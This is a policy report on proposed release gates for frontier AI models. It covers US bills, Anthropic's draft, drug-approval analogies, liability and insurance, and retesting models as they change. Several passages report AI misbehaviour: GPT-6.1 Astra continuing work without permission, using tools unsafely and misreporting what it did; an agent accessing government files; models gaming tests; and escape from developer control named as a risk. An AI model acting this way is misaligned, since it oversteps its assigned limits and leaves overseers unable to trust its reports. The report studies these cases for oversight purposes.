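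Anthropic has also written a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts, developers that fall under the bill would have to check their models for severe dangers and make their safety plans public, along with reports on new models. They would also have to protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. Outside evaluators, registered with the department, would regularly review each developer and its models. If the evaluators found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours to report it.

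The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model's release or use. The judge could do so only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

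The two proposals differ in when a judge becomes involved. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model before the developer goes to court, whereas Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the department has persuaded a judge. Suppose an evaluator found a severe danger three days before a planned launch and took the full 72 hours allowed to report it. The department would receive the report on launch day. The Secretary could issue a provisional order at once under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft the department would still have to apply to a court and wait for a ruling.

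The lists of dangers also differ. The FRONTIER Act includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are missing from Baker Botts' account of Anthropic's draft. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent might therefore justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act but not a court order under Anthropic's draft. The Act also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

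The department would also have little precedent to rely on. Baker Botts note that none of the incidents that leading laboratories have recently disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. To win, the government would have to convince a judge that something much worse than any known AI incident was likely to happen soon. The government's main evidence would be test results, and a developer could respond with favourable tests of its own.

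Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it would need a court order first. That requirement could have helped the company against the department's export-control order in June. But it would also protect Anthropic's competitors, and a company can have unselfish reasons to want an independent judge to review the government's orders. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, so both companies accept binding federal regulation in principle.

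### Australia

Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation would mainly require frontier companies that operate in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents, according to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026). Australian officials arguing for binding rules have cited an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed government files linked to an old Medicare data portal.

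As described, the law would require evaluation, but a company would not need approval to release its system. An evaluator's bad finding could embarrass the company or lead to action under other laws. Parliament had not passed the bill by mid-November.

### What happens to state law

Congress also has to decide whether a federal law should override, or preempt, state AI laws. That choice could determine whether any bill passes. Developers would prefer one set of rules, while supporters of strict state laws fear that a weak federal law would replace them.

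Obernolte and Trahan have proposed two different ways to override state AI laws. Their draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws that regulate AI models but not those that regulate how the models are used. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that this override would have expired after three years. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Its override has no expiry date.

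The Act would probably displace the Illinois law that requires annual audits. It would also stop a state from requiring outside approval before release if the purpose was to limit catastrophic risk. Whether it would displace the emergency stop orders proposed in California is less certain, because an order to halt a model is not clearly an audit, a disclosure or a report. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

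Since the election, Trahan has been reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a state could add its own release gate. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

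The Senate negotiators' draft and Anthropic's draft would both partly override state law. Anthropic's would displace some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These are much the same subjects as in the FRONTIER Act.

### The next Congress

All pending bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

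House members had begun to prepare in November, when Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline for an AI bill. The House plans that month would also have let officials order corrections to a model, rather than only approve or block it. More than two dozen members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with leaders from both parties.

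Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee when the majority changes. His likely successor is Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired it until 2025. Her framework, published in October, calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, and for audits to confirm that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a covered model. MeriTalk reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards. If release required a favourable audit, the auditor could in effect block it. A bill would have to specify who acts when a developer fails the audit.

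Democrats cannot pass such a bill alone. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so they would need at least four Republicans. President Trump could then veto the bill. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and he has encouraged the industry to police itself. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favour, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to vote to override.

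Congress could avoid a veto by attaching AI rules to a bill that the president needs, as members are now trying to do by adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Trump could also change his mind, particularly if his Super Intelligence Force recommends binding rules in its report, which is due by 1 February. The accord he signed with six companies leaves room for later legislation.

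Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus among Democrats in early December on which core ideas would go into a final bill, or on whether it should preempt state laws. Some future committee chairs oppose a special House panel on AI because it could take over part of their work. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, an institute that campaigns for outside audits, was still more hopeful than a year earlier because the public is paying attention and states are passing their own laws.

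On the evidence so far, a law on testing, audits and incident reports is more likely to pass than a permit system. A narrow emergency power falls in between. It has had support from both parties and a leading developer, but its supporters still disagree about whether an official or a judge should make the decision.

| Proposal | What could hold back a release | Position in early December 2026 | Prospects in 2027 |
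|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal risk evaluation bill | Fines for deploying without submitting information to the Energy Department | In committee since September 2025 | Uncertain; has sponsors from both parties |
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | 21 days' access for the National Security Agency, with no power to refuse | Introduced without co-sponsors | Poor on its own; parts could join a larger bill |
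| Warner–Schatz–Kim bill | 45 days' access for an AI Safety Board | Blocked by Cruz | Better under a Democratic majority, but needs Republican votes |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | A government decision, open to challenge in court | Still a draft when last reported in September | Depends on whether Klobuchar's party takes it up |
| FRONTIER Act | An emergency order by the Commerce Secretary | Trahan is rewriting it | Among the strongest, but may lose its Republican author |
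| Sanders–Casar bill | No release without federal approval | In committee | Very poor while Trump can veto it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge's order at the Commerce Department's request | Shared privately with members of Congress | More likely to supply wording than to pass as written |

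## The case for a release gate and the case against it

The bills before Congress differ on who could hold back a model and what evidence would justify it. There is also a more basic disagreement about whether anyone outside the company should have that power. Many people who think frontier models are dangerous would rather rely on audits or lawsuits than on a release gate.

### The argument for a gate

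The argument has four premises:

1. A dangerous model can do most of its damage to people who neither built it nor bought it.
2. Some releases cannot be undone.
3. Competition punishes a developer that waits.
4. Only a body that can refuse a release will get developers to produce good evidence of safety.

If all four are true, developers will release some models they should have held back, corrections after release will come too late, and reviewers will not get the evidence they need under a voluntary system.

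A release can be profitable for the developer but bad for everyone else when other people would bear most of the losses from a disaster. Suppose that launching a model a few months early earns its developer $200 million but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the developer $20 billion and other people $500 billion. The developer's expected loss is $20 million, so it profits from launching early. The expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is $520 million, which is more than the launch earns.

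This calculation leaves out what other people gain. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their innovations create. If the early launch were worth another $1 billion to users, it would be the right choice after all. Harm to outsiders is a good reason to have someone outside the company decide, but whoever decides should also count the benefits to outsiders.

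Whether a release can be undone depends on its form. Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did for 19 days in June 2026. Switching a model off does not recover stolen data or cure an infection. For hosted models, the premise that a release cannot be undone therefore holds mainly for harms that are fast and large. Monitoring and withdrawal may be enough for faults that cause harm slowly.

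Some direct evidence of competitive pressure comes from a 2024 Washington Post report, cited in *Certified Safe*, that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. A gate that applies to every competitor would reduce this pressure, because a careful developer would no longer lose ground to a rival that skipped the tests. A voluntary review cannot do this. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that such a review does nothing about a laboratory that is reckless, answers to a foreign adversary or stops cooperating.

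The fourth premise is too strong, since a large enough fine could also make a developer hand over evidence. But legislators often set fines too low. If a new model increases a company's $20 billion annual revenue by 10%, each day on the market brings in about $5.5 million. A fine of $1 million a day, the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would cost the company less than delaying release. A developer can treat such a fine as a business expense, but it can't do that with a refusal to allow release. The best evidence on how much this difference matters comes from medicine.

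### What drug approval requires and what it changed

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. As *Certified Safe* recounts, its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

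The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly sent the application back for more data. The manufacturer never got approval, though it had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called a trial. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

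A company now tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then notifies the FDA that it wants to begin human trials. The trials may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. They usually go through three phases, growing from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients, and the later phases normally compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company submits all the results, and a team of reviewers has six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug. Monitoring continues after approval.

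The 1962 law allows a rough before-and-after comparison of the effects of a regulator's power to refuse approval. Between 1938 and 1962, companies had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. When the FDA later had outside experts examine about 3,400 products from those years, it concluded that roughly three in ten were ineffective. After 1962, companies had to run controlled trials before selling a drug, and they complied. Medical researchers were already adopting such trials, so the law was not the only cause of the change.

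A regulator usually demands more evidence before a launch than a company would demand of itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell explain this effect in *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

### The cost of slow and mistaken approvals

Patients can die while they wait for a drug. According to *Certified Safe*, the median FDA review took 32.5 months in 1980. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law had done more harm than good, because the number of new drugs reaching the market fell by more than half. Critics replied that some of the missing drugs would have been useless and that the decline had begun before the law.

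In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees so it could hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. By 2022 the median review took 11 months, even though the agency was approving more drugs. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. By their most pessimistic estimate, drugs from the same period that later proved unsafe had led to the loss of 56,000 years.

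Deadlines may also have caused mistakes. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. Even a full review can miss a common danger. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. An FDA scientist, David Graham, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

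This evidence favours a well-staffed gate over a slow one, but does not show that patients would be better off without a gate. The 1992 reform kept the trials and shortened the wait for a decision. However, an 11-month review would be far too slow for AI models, which developers often replace within a few months.

Reviewers also have a reason to be too cautious. The public can see the victims of a drug like Vioxx and blame the officials who approved it, while nobody can name the patients who died because a good drug came late. An official who approves AI models would face the same pressure.

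### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI if it were copied unchanged. They argue, among other things, that the product is hard to define, that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, that the risks can spread from one person or system to others, and that many companies take part in building and using a model.

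A drug keeps the same formula from the trial to the pharmacy, but a model's behaviour can change with further training, new tools or a cleverly worded prompt. An authority may therefore learn little from the version it approves about what people will be using six months later. A drug also has a stated use and dose, and although doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, its uses are limited. People can use the same AI model to write a school essay or to attack a power company.

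The most important difference between drug trials and AI evaluations is what they can measure. Researchers who test a heart drug on 10,000 patients can count the heart attacks and compare them with the number in the placebo group. AI evaluators cannot count catastrophes, so they measure abilities that might contribute to one and then have to judge how much those abilities would contribute.

The FDA faces these problems with medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which does not commit it to any policy. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers it impractical to test every input such a device might receive. It is exploring an approach closer to the way doctors qualify, with a broad test of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from real or realistic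 clinical work. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency may accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If the FDA needs this approach for devices with a medical purpose, an authority for general-purpose models would need it even more, and its approvals would have to work like a licence that it can review and withdraw.

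Comparing AI models to drugs understates the case for a release gate in one respect. A patient who takes a drug accepts most of the risk and usually has a doctor's advice, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

A Just Security article argues that the comparison works well enough for hacking, because a model either exploits a software flaw or does not. Its author works for Mike Posner of New York University, who had proposed mandatory review before release, so the article comes from a supporter of the idea. The point about measurement is sound, but no test result can determine how many successful attacks, against what defences, make a model too dangerous to release, so somebody still has to decide that.

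### Weak tests and the cost of waiting

Opponents of a gate can accept the argument above about harm to outsiders and still object that AI tests are too weak to determine whether a model should be released. Poor elicitation or evaluation awareness can make a dangerous model look safe, and if a test misses enough dangerous models, a pass no longer justifies release. Official approval might then do harm by making customers less careful.

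However, without a gate, the developer makes the release decision on the same weak evidence, and it has money at stake. The weakness of the tests is a better argument for limited approvals, close monitoring and modest official language than for leaving the decision to the company. It is also a strong argument against a system that can only approve or refuse a release.

Delaying a release also has drawbacks. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them, so holding it back can leave hospitals and banks exposed for longer. According to The Washington Times (2026), the industry reportedly worried that the 90-day review in an early draft of Trump's executive order would disrupt product timelines and might keep companies from sharing models with allied countries for safety testing.

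A release gate can give some defenders early access to a model. MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models* reports that Anthropic did this on its own in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies because the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities. Early access works less well for small organisations, such as a rural hospital without a security team, which may have to wait until a supplier builds the model into a product. It also does nothing for people who would have used the model for medicine or research, and an authority that ignored either loss would refuse release too often.

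### Large firms, officials and rivals abroad

A fixed cost burdens the smallest companies most. If an application costs $20 million in tests, staff and legal advice, that is 0.1 percent of a year's revenue for a developer with $20 billion, but 4 percent for one with $500 million. *Certified Safe* notes that experienced applicants are also likely to get approval faster and with less evidence.

The blueprint treats this as an easy problem, because few small companies can afford to train a frontier model and the government could subsidise any that do. But it also cites a 2024 projection that the cost of training a model as capable as one at the 10²⁶ computing threshold would fall from over $150 million that year to $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. If costs fall anything like that fast, the authority will have to choose, even with subsidies, between requiring applications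 from very small developers and letting capable models through without review.

Another objection is that companies could capture the authority, or that politicians could use it to reward friends. The history of the executive order on voluntary review lends this some support. In May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign the order. Lawfare reported that it called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. The cancellation reportedly followed calls to the president from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version Trump signed in June gave the government much less time for its review.

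Executives who are willing to call a president about a voluntary review would have more reason to pressure an official who could stop a launch. But politics has played a role without a gate too, since the government used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the signing. A formal gate would at least give a developer the reasons for a decision and a way to appeal it.

Capture can also happen without any pressure, when officials know less than the company. The Federal Aviation Administration has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other specialists for certifying aircraft and still relied too much on Boeing. The American AI centre gets $10 million a year. According to *Certified Safe*, about 5 percent of AI researchers with doctorates work in government. If an authority had to take developers' explanations on trust, its approval would be a formality, so Congress would have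 to pay for staff before it could expect much from the power to refuse release.

The Trump administration's main concern is foreign competition. Its executive order says that America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". *Certified Safe* supports approval before release but raises some of the same concerns. It notes that no developer's lead lasts longer than a year, and describes the burden of regulation as one of the hardest problems for its plan. Critics often blame a similar approval system for the decline of American nuclear power, although other causes probably contributed.

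How much a gate would help rivals depends on whether it applies before training or before public release. If it applies only to public release, the developer can keep training and improving its models while it waits, so it loses mostly revenue rather than research time. Foreign companies that sell in the United States would face the same rule. A gate before training would slow research, but it could also require developers to protect their models against theft, and a rival gains more from stealing a model than from a month's delay in a competitor's launch. An American gate could not stop rivals from releasing models elsewhere.

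### Free speech

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, government orders that stop expression before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that publication would damage national security. If releasing a model is a form of speech, a release gate would have to meet a very demanding standard.

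The closest precedents concern software. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the question remained open. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

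The second case would support a gate based on hacking or weapons ability. The argument for protecting model weights as speech is also weaker than the one for source code, because programmers write code partly for one another to read, and nobody can read weights. Developers could answer that a model's output is speech and that users have a right to receive it. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but no higher court has clearly settled the question.

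The procedure for blocking a release would matter as much as the purpose. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed a licensing system only if the censor acted within a short, fixed time, went to court to justify a ban and carried the burden of proof there. If the same rules applied to AI models, Anthropic's draft, which requires the government to persuade a judge, would be much safer from legal challenge than open-ended approval like that used for drugs. China's filing system uses approval to keep chatbots in line with official politics, which is the kind of control the courts fear. Courts probably would, and should, strike down an American law that let officials consider the opinions in a model's output.

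### Whether developers already gate themselves

Some opponents argue that a gate is unnecessary because developers hold back dangerous models themselves. Their best example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 and shelved in late September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the company's tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done.

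Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not identify publicly. Jain said OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", so it gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model is also more likely to exceed the limits of its assignment.

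The decision shows that a developer can withhold its own product, even at some disadvantage to itself and just before its annual conference for software developers. But the model's faults, exceeding its instructions and misreporting its work, would also have annoyed paying customers, so OpenAI's commercial interest matched the public's. Self-restraint is harder when a model serves customers well but also helps attackers. OpenAI faced that choice with the original GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for hacking and released with safeguards.

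Outsiders also know too little about the decision to count on the company to make the same choice again. OpenAI chose the tests and set the pass mark, and it could have set the mark lower. The company was under unusual scrutiny after a summer of incidents with its agents. Jain says that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). That leaves open what bar applies to models its own staff use.

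Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a voluntary rule can change. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence for the premise about competition, because a company that had promised to pause later made that promise depend on its rivals.

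Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview only weeks after dropping the pledge, so it was still willing to be cautious. Without the pledge, though, it decides each time whether to be. Hatheway objects that the public is "relying on the discretion of a small number of executives". Those executives have made some good decisions, but less careful ones would have the same freedom.

### Liability, audits and insurance

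A government that wants more caution from developers has other tools:

| Approach | When it takes effect | Who judges the risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Before release | An official or a judge | Dangers that tests miss; political pressure |
| Liability | After harm, though the threat works earlier | A court | Harm too large for the developer to pay for |
| Published audits | When customers, investors or officials react | The auditor, then the readers | Harm to people who are not customers |
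| Insurance | When the insurer sets its price and terms | The insurer | Disasters with no record of past losses |

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes. It does not delay release, and it covers dangers that officials did not think to list. It works best for ordinary accidents, because a developer can lose only what it has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer's own expected loss is $20 million, or $10 million if victims win half their cases. In that second case, the developer has a financial reason to spend at most $10 million on a precaution that would be worth up to $100 million to society. The gap is smaller for the richest developers, which could pay far more.

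*Certified Safe* gives two reasons to expect that victims would often lose in court. Negligence is hard to prove when experts themselves understand a model poorly, and a company that follows the industry's usual practice can normally defend itself, even if the whole industry is careless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, offers a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a developer pays while it still has the money.

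A release gate can weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits over its safety. If Congress created an approval system for AI without preserving the right to sue, people harmed by a mistakenly approved system might be unable to get compensation.

Published audits require less of the government than a release gate, because nobody has to decide whether a model may be released. They can damage a developer's reputation, warn buyers or give legislators grounds to act, but their effect depends on whether readers care about the findings. A bank will avoid a model that leaks its data, but it may still buy one that does its work very well and also helps strangers attack water companies. When a model endangers people other than its buyer, somebody must have the power to act on the audit.

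Insurance can put a price on risk. American insurers have inspected steam boilers since the 1860s and refused to cover unsafe ones, which gave factory owners a reason to repair them. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn the odds, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe they could learn from, and one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 it required reactor operators to carry private insurance and limited their liability beyond that coverage. If the law made insurance a condition of releasing a model, insurers would in effect decide which models could be released. They would have a financial reason to judge the risks correctly, but only for losses they might have to cover.

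Audits, liability and insurance work better together than alone. Audits produce evidence that courts and insurers can use, and liability gives companies a reason to want insurance. But none of them can stop a particular release in the week before it happens. The case for a release gate is therefore strongest when a release can't be undone or could cause more harm than any company could compensate for, and much weaker for ordinary faults in a hosted model.

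### Who wants a gate

The Trump administration has been on both sides of the debate over a release gate. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Miami Herald cites a report that he confirmed the White House was studying an order that would let it block unsafe models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes resistance from the technology industry and other parts of the White House. Four weeks after Hassett's remarks, Trump signed an order that kept the review voluntary.

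Developers disagree about a release gate. Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI supported risk assessment before deployment as part of licensing, and the company reportedly backed the tougher order in May 2026. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed it, warning that it would damage the economy. Anthropic wants the government to have to convince a judge. OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of the testing that a gate would require, so a mandatory system would cost them less than it would a newcomer. This advantage is a reason to examine their proposals closely, but not to dismiss them.

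Several groups that campaign for stricter rules ask for less than a release gate. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They called for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set and enforced by the government. They did not expressly ask for a power to block releases, although a government might need one to enforce a safety standard. AVERI also supports required audits for all frontier developers, the Associated Press reports.

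Others consider a gate too weak. Bernie Sanders wants both a gate for advanced models and a permanent ban on superintelligence. In December a new group, Irreplaceable, began a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but that opinion is equally consistent with supporting audits, a gate or a halt.

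## Re-evaluating models as they change

An approval covers only the version of a model that evaluators tested. If an authority never required a second test, the public would soon be using versions that nobody outside the company had examined.

### What can change after a test

Seven kinds of change can make a model more dangerous than it was when tested, but only two of them, a new checkpoint and fine-tuning, alter the model itself.

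| Change | How it can raise the risk | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| A new checkpoint, meaning a version saved later in training | Stronger or entirely new abilities | The developer |
| Fine-tuning | Restores a suppressed ability or wears away refusals | The developer, some customers, anyone who holds the weights |
| Added tools or memory | The model can act on outside systems, or continue a plan from one session to the next | The developer or a customer |
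| More computing per answer | The model solves tasks that it used to fail | The developer or a user |
| Weaker safeguards | More forbidden requests get through | The developer |
| Wider access | More people try to misuse the model | The developer |
| Better methods | Users get more out of the same model | Users |

A model can solve more tasks when it is allowed to use more computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has six hacking tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

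Wider access matters even if the model and its safeguards stay the same. If one user in 100,000 would try to misuse a model, 1,000 vetted partners probably include none of them, while 100 million customers include about 1,000. A test of safeguards that was good enough for the partners may not be good enough for the public.

Better methods for using a model are the hardest change to regulate because no one decides to introduce them. Users share prompts and build scaffolds, the programs that let a model plan, use tools and check its own work. The developer has nothing to declare, and the version number stays the same. An authority can find out what the model can now do only by retesting it with the new methods or by learning how people are using it.

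Changes can also create risks in combination that testing each one separately would miss. Storing notes between sessions may be harmless in a model that can't reach a network, and a network tool may be tolerable in a model that keeps nothing between sessions. A model with both could map a company's systems one day and attack them the next.

### The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

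In May the institute published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a second network that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that network before. The institute concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what frontier AI can do, even without a new release.

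*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April, and attributes the Cooling Tower success to the stronger version. The institute's April results therefore appear to describe a weaker model than the one the partners already had, and the public did not learn of the difference until May.

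The network results alone do not prove that the newer version is better. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older version succeeded in 3 of 10. If the versions were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 37 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 percent before they rule out luck, and the newer version would have needed 9 successes to meet that standard.

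The same success rates would be more convincing in a larger sample:

| Attempts by each version | Successes | Chance of so large a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 6 | 37 percent |
| 20 | 6 and 12 | 11 percent |
| 30 | 9 and 18 | 4 percent |

An evaluator planning a test can't count on seeing exactly those rates. If the true rates are 30 and 60 percent, 10 attempts by each version give only about a 12 percent chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 50 attempts by each version. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 50 attempts could use 5 billion tokens. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 30 to 40 percent, would take about 375 attempts by each version.

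Cooling Tower adds a little evidence. Epoch gives every other model 0 in 10 there, and a gap between 0 and 3 would arise by chance about 21 percent of the time. Combining many tests gives better evidence. Epoch built an index from about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found the April version roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. On the benchmarks that used the early checkpoint, Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead of the trend. So the newer version is probably better, although ten attempts at one network were too few to show it.

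Evaluators can also learn more from each attempt by comparing the number of steps completed. If they only count successes, an attempt that stopped at step 31 looks the same as one that stopped at step 3.

### When to test again

A rule can require retesting on a schedule, after growth in computing or measured ability, after a change that the developer declares, or after an incident. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* uses all of these. Under its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), developers should run lighter tests, which may be automated, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Developers choose these points and may define them by time, computing used in training, stage of development, user access, computing used per answer or the tools available to the model. A bad result should lead to a deeper assessment.

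A developer must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The advantage of a fixed interval is that nobody has to notice a change first, so the updates can cover better methods that users have found. But six months is a long time in this field. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow about 2.4-fold between two reports.

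The Code also excuses the developer from the six-monthly update in some cases, for example when it will release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a model that will soon be surpassed, but customers may keep using the older model for a long time.

Developers' own early policies tied re-evaluation more closely to computing. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Such rules are easy to check against company records, but they work poorly when a small amount of training has a large effect, as when someone fine-tunes a model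 to stop refusing requests.

A rule for re-evaluation can also depend on a model's measured capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every developer policy it studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, along with commitments to evaluate whether models were approaching them. To reduce the work involved, a developer can run a lighter test often and use its result to decide when to run a full evaluation. METR (2025) uses this approach in its template for developers writing a framework under the EU Code, which specifies when to run both lighter and full evaluations.

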